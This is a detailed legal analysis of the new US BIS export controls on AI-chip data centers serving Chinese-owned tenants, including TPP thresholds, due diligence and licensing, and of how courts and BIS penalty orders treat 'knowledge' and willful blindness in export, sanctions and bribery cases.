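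The control covers "direct or indirect access", so it can apply when a Japanese reseller rents the servers and sublets them to a company in Shanghai. It also applies however small the share of US content is. Morrison Foerster describes this as a "see-through" provision, meaning that a foreign company can't avoid the control by building a US chip into its own machine.

The threshold applies to the data center, not the order. As BIS describes the control, a seller needs a license if its items are "destined for use" in a data center that will provide the restricted amount of computing. On that wording, the requirement covers every controlled server going to the site, including those that will serve only Japanese tenants. If a data center already rents more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese companies, a seller with knowledge of this may need a license to send it one more server.

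Operators also can't stay under the threshold just by using several buildings. The rule adds up computing power across "linked data centers", which are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. Suppose the cloud company rents a Chinese customer 60 servers in Osaka and 40 in Fukuoka. The total is 100 servers if the two sites are linked, but each site counts separately if they share only an owner. A seller can't tell from the delivery address whether the sites are linked and would have to ask how the customer's network works.

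The control still applies after delivery. A later change from Japanese to Chinese tenants can require a license even if the operator was not a party to the original export. General Prohibition Ten restricts what the server maker can do for those machines if it learns of a change made without a required license.

Section 744.24 is stricter than the May 2025 policy statement because it can apply to a seller that knows only who will rent the computing power and how much, and nothing about weapons or intelligence. But BIS must still prove knowledge. A seller doesn't need a license under section 744.24 merely because it is unsure about the tenants, whereas section 744.23 has a stricter rule on uncertainty about chip factories.

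### What "robust due diligence" adds

The rule's introduction calls for "robust due diligence" by chip exporters, foundries and data centers. This is the closest BIS has come to imposing a general duty to investigate every buyer of AI chips, although the introduction may not be binding.

BIS describes the due diligence as "part of complying with this new control", which could mean two things. A company might violate the rule by failing to check, even if all its customers turn out to be Japanese. Or BIS might be giving practical advice that a company can't expect to comply without checking. The rule's use of the word "knowledge" supports the second reading. When the Treasury Department wanted investors in Chinese technology to inquire, it wrote an inquiry standard into its investment rule. Treasury also helped write the chip rule, but section 744.24 still relies on "knowledge", the EAR's older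 term.

The due diligence that BIS describes is also broader than the license requirement. A seller is supposed to look for "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in a D:5 country or Macau, whereas the license requirement depends on where the company and its ultimate parent are headquartered. If a Shanghai fund owns 15 percent of the Japanese cloud company and a Tokyo family owns the rest, the stake doesn't make the company Chinese for licensing purposes. BIS would still expect the seller to find the stake, and the seller should then ask whether the fund has any control over the business and whether the fund's other companies will be tenants.

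The distributor and the server maker both handle the finished machines, and a server maker that ships abroad is a "chip exporter" in any ordinary sense. A chip designer that sells GPUs to a server maker in California exports nothing in that sale, so the sentence doesn't clearly apply to it. But the designer may know more than anyone about which cloud companies are expanding.

If a case arose, BIS could use the sentence in the introduction as it uses red flags, to show that the seller knew what to check and chose not to. It probably would not need to argue that the introduction is binding. After November 2026, a server maker that never asked who would use a large cluster would have trouble calling this normal practice. BIS's argument would be weaker if the seller asked, received a plausible but false answer, and had no reason to doubt it.

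### Data centers that already had Chinese tenants

BIS also applied the new control to existing arrangements. A data center that was already providing more than the threshold to Chinese companies has until February 17, 2027 (90 days from November 19, 2026) to get a license to continue. If it continues without one, it may "face future export restrictions". A regulation would normally make the conduct a violation. BIS probably chose this consequence because an operator that keeps the same chips in the same place for the same tenants isn't exporting or transferring anything, but BIS can still stop sellers from supplying it.

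If the server maker is due to deliver another 50 servers in March 2027, it should therefore ask beforehand whether the operator has obtained its license. The new delivery is an export, so if the server maker knows that the site is above the threshold, it needs its own license for that delivery, regardless of what happens to the old servers.

Morrison Foerster considers what BIS wrote about the period before the rule "contestable", and the history gives operators a strong case against it. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* describes BIS's position of 2009 and 2014, which left cloud computing outside the EAR. The May 2025 policy statement also supports the operators' case, because BIS would have had little reason to describe the limited cases involving weapons and military intelligence if all large rentals to Chinese companies had already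 needed a license.

BIS calls the new control a "logical extension of existing controls", and the existing requirement covers chips "for" companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent. The word "for" could support a claim that the existing requirement covered some past deals. For example, if an operator in Malaysia bought 5,000 GPUs to fill one contract with a company in Beijing, BIS might argue that the chips were always for the Beijing company, even though the operator owned them. This argument is much less persuasive for an ordinary cloud company with many tenants, and it fits poorly with BIS's earlier position on cloud computing.

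The dispute affects sellers as well as operators. Anyone who services the machines and knows the facts could violate General Prohibition Ten, but only if the earlier deployments were unlawful. Until BIS or a court decides whether they were, a vendor that relied on the position that they were lawful has a respectable argument that it did not know of any violation.

### Licenses for five more countries

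BIS addressed the risk of diversion in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil by requiring a license regardless of what the seller knows. The requirement excludes sales to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States if the seller reports them. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting other officials.

A seller in these countries has to prove that its customer qualifies for the exclusion, so it must check ownership in every case. If the Japanese distributor sends ten servers to a customer in Kuala Lumpur, it needs a license even if it has investigated the customer thoroughly and found nothing wrong. BIS judges the risk when it reviews the application, and the seller's remaining task is to tell BIS the truth about the buyer.

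The requirement may also cause some buyers to move. A front company that would have ordered from Singapore can set up in Japan instead, where an order still needs no license unless the customer or the use is restricted. BIS wrote that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might impose new license requirements on them. Sellers to unlisted countries have reason to look more closely at new customers whose managers or previous business were in one of the five listed countries.

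### How many of the Japanese servers reach the threshold

TPP is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. The law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates the Diffusion Rule's quota of 790,000,000 TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs, which also works out to about 15,800 each.

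At that figure, 760 H100s, or 95 servers, exceed the threshold. The Japanese order has a total TPP of about 32.4 million, so the cloud company would exceed the threshold by renting out 37 percent of its servers to Chinese-owned customers.

| Share rented to Chinese-owned customers | Servers | GPUs | TPP | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 26 | 208 | 3,286,400 | No |
| 25 percent | 64 | 512 | 8,089,600 | No |
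| 36.7 percent | 94 | 752 | 11,881,600 | No |
| 37.1 percent | 95 | 760 | 12,008,000 | Yes |
| 50 percent | 128 | 1,024 | 16,179,200 | Yes |
| 100 percent | 256 | 2,048 | 32,358,400 | Yes |

As chips improve, it takes fewer servers to exceed the threshold. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 334 of them exceed it, which takes 42 eight-GPU servers. A customer that replaces its H100s with the same number of B200s could exceed the threshold without taking on any new tenants.

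The table assumes that each server belongs to one tenant at a time, but cloud companies often sell server time by the hour. If a Chinese customer has all 256 servers every night and Japanese customers have them during the day, the Chinese customer uses half of the computing over 24 hours but has access to 32.4 million TPP while it is connected. Since TPP measures capacity at a given moment, the 32.4 million figure seems more natural. Adding up the TPP of all Chinese-owned tenants is also safer than measuring each tenant separately, because BIS refers to "aggregate" TPP. Morrison Foerster identifies the way the rule adds up computing power as a key issue for industry comments.

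The seller's knowledge has to cover how many servers the tenants will use as well as who the tenants are. Suppose the cloud company shows the server maker a signed contract with a Chinese-owned game developer for 64 servers. That is well below the threshold, so the server maker can ship without a license under section 744.24. If the contract also gives the developer an option on 32 more, the total could reach 96, and 95 is enough to exceed the limit. The server maker then has to judge how likely the developer is to use the option. If the cloud company's budget already counts the income from all 96 servers, the probability is high.

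Before it ships, the server maker therefore needs answers to several questions that would have been unusual a few years ago:

- Where is the cloud company's ultimate parent headquartered, and who else owns or controls part of the company?
- Which tenants have reserved capacity, where are their ultimate parents, and can they sublet it?
- How much computing power does the site already provide to Chinese-owned tenants, on this vendor's machines or anyone else's?
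- Does the site share workloads with other data centers, and who uses those?
- If the company relies on the exemption for recommender systems, what is the tenant actually going to run?

The cloud company may refuse to name its tenants, since its customer list is its most valuable commercial information. It could instead agree in the sales contract to limit what it rents to Chinese-owned companies to less than, say, 80 servers' worth of computing power across all linked sites, and to let an independent auditor check the accounts. Eighty H100 servers total 10,112,000 TPP, which leaves some room for mistakes. The promise would mean little if the company couldn't find out who owned its tenants, so the server maker should ask to see how it checks ownership.

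## What courts have held about deliberate ignorance

If the server maker asks none of these questions and the servers are diverted, BIS may argue that the maker's failure to ask amounts to knowledge. No published court decision appears to settle what the definition of knowledge in section 772.1 requires, so lawyers rely on rulings about similar standards in drug, patent, bribery and sanctions cases.

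BIS penalties rarely reach a judge because companies usually settle. FedEx gave up its right to judicial review in both of its settlements, as Millett notes. Even a contested case can end in a settlement. BIS accused Yuri Montgomery of 14 violations in 2008, and the two sides submitted a settlement proposal after an administrative law judge had recommended a decision, according to BIS's *Yuri I. Montgomery, Respondent; Final Decision and Order*. BIS has also only recently begun to rely on the broader part of the definition of knowledge in large cases. Hughes Hubbard's *$140M US Export Controls Enforcement Action*, from the law firm where Huneke practices, describes the $140 million settlement as the first significant corporate settlement based expressly on the full definition.

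### *Jewell* and *Global-Tech*

The best-known criminal case is the Ninth Circuit's *U.S. v. Jewell* (1976). Charles Jewell drove into the United States with 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment behind the rear seat. He testified that he didn't know the drugs were there. But there was evidence that he knew about the compartment, had reason to think it held marijuana, and avoided making sure so that he could deny responsibility if caught. The trial judge told the jury that it could convict him even if he was unaware of the drugs, provided his ignorance came "solely and entirely" from a conscious purpose to avoid the truth.

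A majority of the appeals court approved. Judge James Browning reasoned that a person who stays ignorant on purpose is as blameworthy as one who knows. He also pointed out that people ordinarily claim to "know" things they are not certain of, so knowledge can include awareness of a high probability. He took that phrase from the Model Penal Code, which is also the source of the EAR's wording.

The jury instruction in *Jewell* did not mention a high probability, and it made no exception for a driver who honestly believed the car contained no drugs. The Ninth Circuit's current model instruction, *Deliberate Ignorance*, requires jurors to find that the defendant was aware of a high probability that a fact was true and deliberately avoided learning the truth. They may not find knowledge if the defendant actually believed otherwise or was merely careless. A seller on trial in California could therefore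 ask for an exception for sincere belief, which the EAR definition omits.

The Supreme Court set out its own test in 2011 in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB*, a patent case about deep fryers. Sunbeam, an American company, had asked the Hong Kong manufacturer Pentalpha to supply fryers. Pentalpha copied everything except the cosmetic features of a fryer made by the French company SEB. It had bought the fryer in Hong Kong, where SEB's products carried no US patent markings. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check for patents but did not mention that it had copied SEB's design. The lawyer missed SEB's patent, and Pentalpha started selling to Sunbeam.

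SEB had to prove that Pentalpha knew it was encouraging Sunbeam to infringe a patent. A lower court had accepted proof that Pentalpha disregarded a known risk, but Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the Supreme Court, required more. To be willfully blind, a person must actually believe that a fact is highly probable and must deliberately avoid learning it. Alito distinguished willful blindness from recklessness, in which a person knows only of a substantial and unjustified risk, and from negligence, in which a person should have known of the risk but did not.

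Pentalpha still lost. Its president held many US patents and knew that products made for overseas markets usually lack US patent markings. Alito could see no motive for not informing the lawyer except to create "plausible deniability". A server maker would take a similar risk if it asked outside counsel to approve the Japanese order without disclosing the payment from Hong Kong.

Justice Anthony Kennedy, who had dissented in *Jewell* as an appeals judge, dissented again. He argued that willful blindness is not knowledge, because a person can think a fact highly probable and still conclude that it is false. In his view, judges should not widen a law by analogy. This objection is weaker against the EAR, because BIS wrote "high probability" into the definition of knowledge.

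### Whether a seller has to do something to stay ignorant

Suppose the server maker's account manager reads about the cloud company's plans for Shanghai, thinks diversion is very likely, and processes the order without saying anything. Nobody has blocked any information or told the sales team to keep quiet. The company could argue that the second requirement in *Global-Tech* is not met because it took no deliberate action to avoid the truth.

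The argument probably fails under the EAR. The patent provision in *Global-Tech* did not mention knowledge, so the Court had to supply a standard. BIS wrote its own standard, which lists "conscious disregard of facts known to a person" separately from "willful avoidance of facts". The first phrase would be redundant if BIS had to prove avoidance in every case.

Some criminal courts don't require active steps either. In *United States v. Fofanah*, a Second Circuit case about stolen cars, Judge Pierre Leval wrote separately that ignorance can be a conscious choice even if the defendant takes no affirmative steps to preserve it. In *United States v. Dambelly*, another stolen-car case, the same court relied on his opinion, according to the text published by FindLaw. The Supreme Court had cited several formulas as examples of its second requirement, including one from the Eighth Circuit that covers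 a defendant who saw strong signs of a crime and "intentionally failed to investigate". On that view, deciding not to ask is a deliberate action.

A seller has a better argument that BIS must prove it was aware of a high probability of diversion. The EAR treats "conscious disregard" of known facts as evidence of that awareness. The phrase resembles the Model Penal Code's definition of recklessness, which is consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. But if BIS could prove knowledge merely by showing that a seller ignored a risk, recklessness would be enough. A server maker that ignored a red flag while putting the chance of diversion at 30 percent may have been reckless, but it did not have knowledge. The EAR therefore has a close counterpart to the first requirement in *Global-Tech*, belief in a high probability, but probably not to the second, deliberate action to avoid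 learning the fact.

### *Kozeny* and the bribery law

The bribery law's definition of knowledge is closer to the EAR's, and the main ruling on it is the Second Circuit's *USA v. Bourke* (2011), usually cited as *United States v. Kozeny*. Frederic Bourke's investment company put about $8 million into a venture run by Viktor Kozeny, whom *Fortune* had called the "Pirate of Prague" for his conduct during Czech privatization. The venture was meant to buy Azerbaijan's state oil company, and Kozeny paid officials to approve the sale. A jury convicted Bourke of conspiring to violate the bribery law and of lying to investigators.

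Prosecutors mainly argued that Bourke knew about the bribes. One of Kozeny's lawyers testified that he had explained the scheme to Bourke on a walk in Baku. Their fallback argument was that Bourke had avoided confirming what he suspected. He knew that corruption was pervasive in Azerbaijan and knew Kozeny's reputation. He had also helped create separate American companies and joined their boards instead of the main company's, which let him take part without learning what the main company did.

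The court regarded a recorded telephone call as the strongest evidence. On the call, Bourke asked his lawyers and a fellow investor what they would do if someone at the venture told them about a bribe: "You got knowledge of it. What do you do with that?" Bourke's own lawyer testified to warning him that he could not just look the other way.

Carlson and Huneke cite *Kozeny* to show that the government can prove awareness of a high probability with circumstantial evidence. They list Bourke's awareness of corruption in the country, the particular danger in privatizations and the press reports about his partner, as well as his use of shell companies. A server maker might look similar if it knew that chip smuggling was common, had read a critical article about its distributor and never dealt directly with final customers. But the list leaves out the recording, in which Bourke described his own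 suspicions. The court weighed all the evidence together, so *Kozeny* does not establish that the listed circumstances alone would have been enough.

Prosecutors also called witnesses who had examined the deal for another investor, which did not invest. Bourke objected that this invited the jury to convict him for being less careful. The court allowed the testimony because he had access to the same sources, including the lawyer from Baku. BIS could likewise use evidence that a rival server maker had looked into the Japanese cloud company and refused its order. That would be good evidence if both sellers had the same documents, but it would prove little if the rival had relied on a private tip.

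*Kozeny* is a weaker guide to the definition than the shared wording suggests. The trial judge told the jury that awareness of a high probability was not enough unless Bourke had also avoided final confirmation "because he wanted to be able to deny knowledge". The bribery law's definition includes neither avoidance nor motive. Because the jury instruction required both, the appeals court did not have to decide whether awareness alone could support a conviction. Courts also disagree about whether motive is required. The Ninth Circuit declined to require it in *United States v. Heredia*, a 2007 drug case. A motive requirement would matter to a server maker that learns little about its customers because it has always sold through distributors for ordinary commercial reasons.

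### *Epsilon* and the distributor in Dubai

The D.C. Circuit's *Epsilon Electronics, Inc. v. United States Department of the Treasury* (2017) is the case closest to a sale of hardware through a foreign distributor. Between 2008 and 2012, Epsilon, a California wholesaler of car audio and video equipment, sent 39 shipments worth about $3.4 million to Asra International, a distributor in Dubai. OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, fined Epsilon $4,073,000. OFAC's rules bar an exporter from shipping goods to a foreign buyer if the exporter has "knowledge or reason to know" that the goods are "intended specifically" for Iran.

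The court upheld OFAC's findings on the first 34 shipments. Asra's English-language website advertised ten years of experience in Iran's car audio market, listed dealers only in Iran, and gave addresses in Tehran and Dubai. Epsilon had copied photographs from that site into a gallery labeled "Iran" on its website. A 2008 freight record showed a shipment from Epsilon's address to Asra's Tehran address. Judge Thomas Griffith concluded that the information available to Epsilon indicated that Asra sent everything it bought before 2012 to Iran. OFAC did not have to prove that any of the goods arrived there.

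The last five shipments, in 2012, were different because Asra was by then planning a shop in Dubai. In emails to Epsilon, an Asra manager complained about a competing retailer in the city and worried that the products might not withstand the heat. An Epsilon owner promised him that the Dubai market was "all yours". OFAC's penalty notices did not mention these emails. The emails were all sent after OFAC's first subpoena, so they could have been a cover story, but OFAC never explained why it preferred that interpretation. Nor did it explain why Epsilon would risk a fine of up to $250,000 on a shipment worth little more than $100, as two of the five were.

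The court sent the findings on those five shipments and the whole penalty back to OFAC, without deciding whether Epsilon was liable for the five. Those shipments were worth $35,629 but accounted for $1.25 million of the fine, and OFAC had also cited them as a reason to penalize the other 34 more severely. Epsilon and OFAC settled in 2018 for $1.5 million.

OFAC's test is easier to meet than BIS's. Griffith found that Epsilon had reason to know what was on Asra's website because the site was public. Under the EAR, the contents of a website that nobody at the company had read would not be facts "known to a person". The first 34 shipments might well have met the EAR standard anyway, because the copied photographs showed that Epsilon had used the site. Similarly, if a server maker's marketing staff took a success story from the cloud company's website, the server maker would have trouble denying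 that it had seen a client list there made up entirely of Shanghai companies.

The standard of review also helped OFAC. The court asked only whether OFAC had substantial evidence, which can be less than a preponderance. The court therefore upheld the first 34 findings without deciding whether it would have made the same findings itself.

Epsilon had argued that an exporter isn't responsible for goods that enter a foreign distributor's general stock. Griffith found no such exception for an exporter with reason to know that the distributor specifically intends the goods for Iran. He left open whether it is enough to know that a distributor deals "predominantly" with Iran. The same question would arise with a distributor that sends most of its servers to China but also has real customers in Japan.

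The ruling is also relevant to whether servers shipped through Japan count as exports to China. To interpret OFAC's rule, Griffith looked at the EAR, which treat goods intended for reexport to a country as exports to that country. He concluded that such an export happens when the goods leave, whether or not they reach that country. BIS could cite this against a server maker that shipped to Japan knowing the servers were bound for Shanghai. But Griffith accepted that the destination depends on the sender's intent, which helps a server maker that honestly expected the machines to stay in Japan.

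### Willfulness in criminal cases

Prosecutors must also prove willfulness. The Supreme Court's leading decision on willfulness is *Bryan v. United States* (1998), about a man who sold guns without a federal dealer's license. The Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew his conduct was unlawful, but not that he knew about the licensing requirement.

Appeals courts have applied *Bryan* to arms exports. ArentFox Schiff's *ITAR Criminal Violations* describes a Fourth Circuit ruling against Bishop, who had exported ammunition. The court held it was enough that he believed the export was illegal, even if he did not know what was on the US Munitions List, the State Department's catalogue of controlled weapons.

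The D.C. Circuit took a similar approach in its 2019 decision on Pheerayuth Burden, whose business had exported five assault-rifle magazines and a grenade-launcher mount. The judges approved a jury instruction requiring that Burden knew his conduct was unlawful, according to the text in the Caselaw Access Project, a database of court decisions. They also suggested a clearer instruction that would require jurors to find that he was aware of his legal obligation and knowingly violated it. That version would make it harder to convict someone who knew only that he was doing something vaguely improper.

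The distinction could have mattered in the Second Circuit's *United States of America v. Mark Henry* (2018). Henry ran an export business from his home in Queens and sold rocket and missile materials to a buyer acting for Taiwan's military. He gave his American supplier a made-up company name with a freight forwarder's address, and he disguised the goods on customs documents. He also tried to send microwave amplifiers to China and gave their manufacturer a false end-user address. He testified that he did not know he needed licenses and that he had lied for other reasons, such as getting a discount for American users. The jury convicted him on two arms-export counts and acquitted him on a third count, which was brought under the emergency powers law then used to enforce the EAR. The Second Circuit found no error in the trial judge's instructions on willfulness or on conscious avoidance, its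 term for willful blindness.

These rulings concern the Arms Export Control Act. The 2018 export control law also punishes a person who "willfully" commits a violation, so courts will probably read it the same way. A jury may be more willing to believe that a trader didn't know the rules if he dealt in servers than if he dealt in grenade-launcher parts.

Willful blindness to a fact can probably help prove that a defendant acted willfully. In *Spurr v. United States* (1899), the Supreme Court held that a bank officer could act willfully in certifying a check if he purposely kept himself ignorant of whether the customer had the money. Justice Alito cited *Spurr* as an early version of the willful blindness doctrine, though Justice Kennedy thought it only allowed jurors to infer a wrongful purpose.

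A prosecutor would still need evidence about the defendant's view of the law. A trader who avoids confirming that servers are going to Shanghai, but has no idea that sending them there could be illegal, has not acted willfully. False labels and invented customers are good evidence that a trader knew it could be illegal. It is less settled whether a person can be willfully blind to the law itself, for example by telling staff not to ask whether a sale needs a license. Henry denied knowing that he needed a license, and the appeals court accepted a conscious-avoidance instruction at his trial. That gives prosecutors some support, but it does not establish that avoidance alone proves willfulness.

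### What a company knows

Most of these defendants were individuals, whereas a server maker may have thousands of employees. Courts generally treat what employees learn in the course of their work as known to the company, as BIS does in its guidance.

Courts disagree about whether a company can be found to have knowledge when no single employee knows enough. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller checks at once. The bank had to report withdrawals of that size and did not. The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what all its employees knew within the scope of their jobs. The First Circuit approved this instruction because companies could otherwise escape liability by dividing information among departments. Prosecutors could rely on the bank's flagrant indifference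 to its reporting duties to show willfulness.

Other courts have refused to go that far. In *Southland Securities v. INSpire Insurance Solutions* (2004), a securities fraud case, the Fifth Circuit looked to the state of mind of the officials responsible for a statement, rather than to everything known within the company. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), a contractor was accused of concealing conflicts of interest from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in violation of the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government. The D.C. Circuit rejected a jury instruction on collective knowledge because jurors could combine innocent pieces of information held by different employees and find that the company knew its claims were false when no employee did.

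The disagreement matters for the server maker, whose account manager, finance department and support engineer each have a separate small doubt about the customer. Under *Bank of New England*, the company knows everything that they know between them. But the EAR definition requires awareness of a high probability, and nobody at the company has that awareness, even if their combined facts would support it. This gives the server maker a strong defense, especially in the D.C. Circuit, although *Science Applications* interpreted a different law.

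The defense that no single employee knew enough is much weaker if someone kept the facts apart on purpose. If a sales director strongly suspects diversion and arranges for finance and support to stop sharing customer records, BIS could show that one person acted to avoid confirming a suspicion, and it would not need to combine what several people knew.

### How far courts would defer to BIS

BIS might argue in a future case that a 55 percent chance of diversion is a "high probability". Under a doctrine called *Auer* deference, courts used to accept an agency's interpretation of its own ambiguous regulation fairly readily. In *Epsilon*, Griffith did not need the doctrine because he agreed with OFAC's reading. The Supreme Court narrowed the doctrine two years later in *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019). A court must now try to resolve the ambiguity itself with the ordinary tools of interpretation. If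 it can't, it defers only to a reasonable reading that is the agency's official position, draws on the agency's expertise and does not unfairly surprise the people it affects.

BIS would have trouble meeting those conditions. "High probability" is an ordinary phrase with a long history in criminal law, and judges know more about it than export officials do. BIS's clearest statement that the phrase means "more likely than not" is in the preamble to its withdrawn 2004 proposal. Its know-your-customer guidance includes a disclaimer that the guidance does not interpret the EAR, so BIS could hardly ask a court to defer to it as an interpretation.

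*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the 2024 decision that ended *Chevron* deference, requires judges to decide for themselves what an unclear statute means, though Congress can still give an agency discretion to fill in details. A company could use the decision to argue that the EAR definition of knowledge goes further than Congress allowed. The argument would be difficult to win because Congress kept the existing export regulations in force when it passed the 2018 Act, as Millett points out, and those regulations included the definition.

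These two decisions may not help a company that BIS has fined. *Loper Bright* rests on the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on judicial review, which do not apply to BIS's functions under the 2018 Act. A company that thinks BIS has misread "high probability" would therefore face the same demanding test as FedEx. Millett, quoting an earlier ruling, wrote that "garden-variety errors of law or fact are not enough" to meet it. The company would have to show that BIS defied a clear command from Congress, which is hard to do when the phrase comes from BIS's own regulation.

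The 1979 Act once allowed companies to appeal directly to the D.C. Circuit, and Iran Air used such an appeal to get its penalty sent back. WTTL (2010), a trade newsletter, reported that Micei, a Macedonian company, also appealed directly to that court over a $126,000 fine and a five-year denial of export privileges. The court held that its power to hear such appeals had lapsed with the Act in 2001, and it transferred the case. The Bureau of Industry and Security's procedural rules mention review in a federal district court, but only "as authorized by law".

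The difference in review can decide a case. In Epsilon's case, the court sent five findings back to OFAC because the agency had not explained its reasoning, a defect that a court might not be able to correct in a BIS case. The D.C. Circuit (2024) set aside a $1 million fine that the Agriculture Department had imposed on Amazon for handling foreign sellers' unlawful imports of plant and animal products. The laws covered anyone who would "aid, abet, cause, or induce" a violation, and the court held that civil liability for aiding and abetting generally requires conscious participation. FedEx had lost over very similar words two years earlier, without access to the ordinary review that Amazon could obtain.

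BIS therefore has more freedom in penalty cases than *Kisor* would suggest, as long as it stays within clear statutory limits. It cannot count on the same freedom in a criminal trial, where the judge instructs the jury on the law. The Supreme Court has said it does not defer to the government's reading of a criminal statute, and lower courts disagree about whether to defer to an agency's reading of a regulation that carries criminal penalties. If prosecutors charge a seller with willfully breaking a rule that requires "knowledge", the judge may have to decide how high a probability the rule requires, and the seller could appeal a conviction in the ordinary way.

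## What BIS has treated as knowledge in its penalty cases

BIS's penalty orders are the best public evidence of what it treats as knowledge, because so few cases reach a court. In some orders, BIS cited emails, addresses and warnings as proof that a company knew of a violation. In others, it imposed large penalties without alleging that the company knew it was breaking the rules.

### How a case becomes an order

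BIS starts a penalty case by sending the company a proposed charging letter, which sets out the facts and lists each alleged violation. BIS's *Proposed Charging Letter* to TE Connectivity, an electronics manufacturer, gave the company 30 days to answer and told it that it could demand a hearing. If TE had not answered, an administrative law judge could have accepted the allegations as true. Under BIS's procedural rules, the judge in an export control case only recommends a decision, which the under secretary who heads BIS can affirm, change or set aside.

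Most companies settle instead. BIS's *Order Relating to Exyte Management GmbH* comes with the settlement agreement signed by Exyte, a German company that designs and builds chip factories. Exyte admitted the conduct, accepted a penalty, and gave up its rights to a hearing and judicial review. In return, BIS agreed not to bring another administrative case over the same transactions. The order has the same legal force as one issued after a full hearing.

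A settlement is weaker evidence of what the law means than a judge's ruling, because no judge decides whether the facts amounted to knowledge. A company may admit a doubtful charge to avoid a larger penalty or the loss of its export privileges. BIS may also drop a knowledge charge in negotiations, so the absence of one doesn't prove that BIS thought the company lacked knowledge. The facts in an order are therefore more reliable than the charges it lists.

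The section BIS cites in a case shows whether it chose to allege knowledge. BIS charges "acting with knowledge" under section 764.2(e), and uses section 764.2(a) or (b) when it does not set out to prove knowledge.

### When employees deceive their own company

An early case raised the question of whose knowledge counts. Timothy Gormley, the export coordinator at Amplifier Research, put fake license numbers on export documents and lied to colleagues about whether sales needed licenses, according to Export Law Blog. The company sold amplifiers controlled for national security reasons to customers in China, Russia and six other places. Koenig and Sitkowski (2014), in *BIS Orders Company to Conduct External Audit in Settlement*, report that the company settled for $500,000 on December 27, 2013. BIS brought 50 charges of unlicensed exports and one of acting with knowledge. BIS noted that Gormley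 was the only employee with access to its electronic licensing system, and that the company had not audited its export procedures.

Export Law Blog accepted that Gormley knew about the violations but doubted that the company did. It argued that the company would have knowledge only if senior managers had ignored red flags, and that failing to run audits was not enough. A reader replied that never checking might itself be "willful avoidance of facts". The blog has the better argument when managers have no reason to be suspicious, because they are then not aware of a high probability of a violation. But BIS didn't need to show what the managers knew if Gormley's own knowledge counted as the company's.

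BIS took that approach more clearly with TE Connectivity, which agreed in August 2024 to pay $5.8 million over 79 exports to China. In 2012 a sales director in TE's Chinese aerospace and defense business told his staff to refer to certain customers, including state-owned military companies, by number, to hide them from TE's compliance staff in the United States. Distributors put the names of other companies on end-use certificates. Some salespeople knew who the real buyers were because the distributors had named them in price inquiries. BIS charged all 54 exports by this business under section 764.2(e), so TE was liable for acting with knowledge even though its employees had hidden what they knew from its compliance department.

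BIS treated TE's sensor business differently, charging its exports of pressure scanners under section 764.2(a) without alleging knowledge. A Hong Kong distributor was secretly buying the scanners for a wind-tunnel research center on the Entity List. The distributor called the center "Mianyang" and held meetings in nearby hotels so that TE's account manager never saw the premises. But the center's name appeared in reports that distributors sent to TE's sales staff, and BIS wrote that TE "should have known" who the end user was. Until October 2018, neither of the two American employees who managed the unit's sales in China could read Chinese.

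The contrast supports the narrow reading of the EAR's definition, under which "should have known" is not enough to establish knowledge. But the evidence is only one charging letter, and BIS may have had other reasons for choosing the milder charge. The letter would still help a server maker whose distributor had mentioned a Shanghai tenant in a long report that nobody read. The server maker would be in a much worse position if its account manager had read the report and hidden it from the compliance staff.

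### Cadence and its customer in Changsha

Cadence Design Systems, a California company that sells chip design tools, settled with BIS in July 2025 for $95.3 million. Its Chinese subsidiary had supplied Central South CAD Center (CSCC), an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology. BIS had added the university to the Entity List in February 2015 for using American components in supercomputers thought to support nuclear weapons work. The subsidiary kept supplying CSCC until September 2020, in 56 sales and loans worth $45.3 million.

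BIS's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* quotes the EAR's definition of knowledge and cites evidence from several departments:

- In May 2015 an employee told colleagues to "be careful" about what they called the customer, because the subject was "too sensitive".
- The customer database gave CSCC's address as 54 Beiya Road, which does not exist. The university's campus includes 54 Deya Road.
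- The subsidiary invited CSCC staff to training abroad in letters addressed to the university's computer school, which stated that the university would pay.
- In 2020 engineers supervised an installation at the university's north gate. A technician described one site as a "military based campus".

These employees hardly needed to infer anything. In the parallel criminal case, the Justice Department's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay Over $140 Million* describes Cadence and its employees as "having knowledge that CSCC was an alias". The case is therefore little help in determining how much doubt a seller can have and still count as aware of a high probability.

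The evidence about Cadence's senior managers and finance staff suggests something closer to a failure to inquire. In 2016 the vice president for the Asia Pacific region wrote that CSCC designed chips for the TianHe supercomputer, the program for which BIS had listed the university. He repeated the point in 2017 to another executive, who replied, "Cool. We can meet their needs." In April 2020 a credit manager reported finding "literally nothing" about CSCC in English, and a colleague had found nothing in Chinese. A finance executive suggested relying on CSCC's payment history instead. Cadence then exported another $15.6 million of goods to CSCC.

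BIS wrote that this information "should have prompted further due diligence" and that Cadence's managers had dealt with the credit problem without passing on their doubts. A server maker's finance department could easily do the same with a payment from Hong Kong. But no charge against Cadence rests only on what the finance staff knew, so the order doesn't establish that a customer's strange lack of public records is enough to show that a seller had knowledge.

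BIS's wording is looser in places than the regulation. In its general allegations, BIS described Cadence as having "reason to know, or awareness of circumstances that should have prompted further due diligence". If awareness of such circumstances were enough, every seller that ignored a red flag would have knowledge. In the individual charges, BIS returned to "reason to know, including awareness of a high probability". BIS also wrote that awareness "may be inferred" from conscious disregard or willful avoidance, where the regulation uses "is inferred", which suggests that BIS does not treat such conduct as conclusive proof of awareness.

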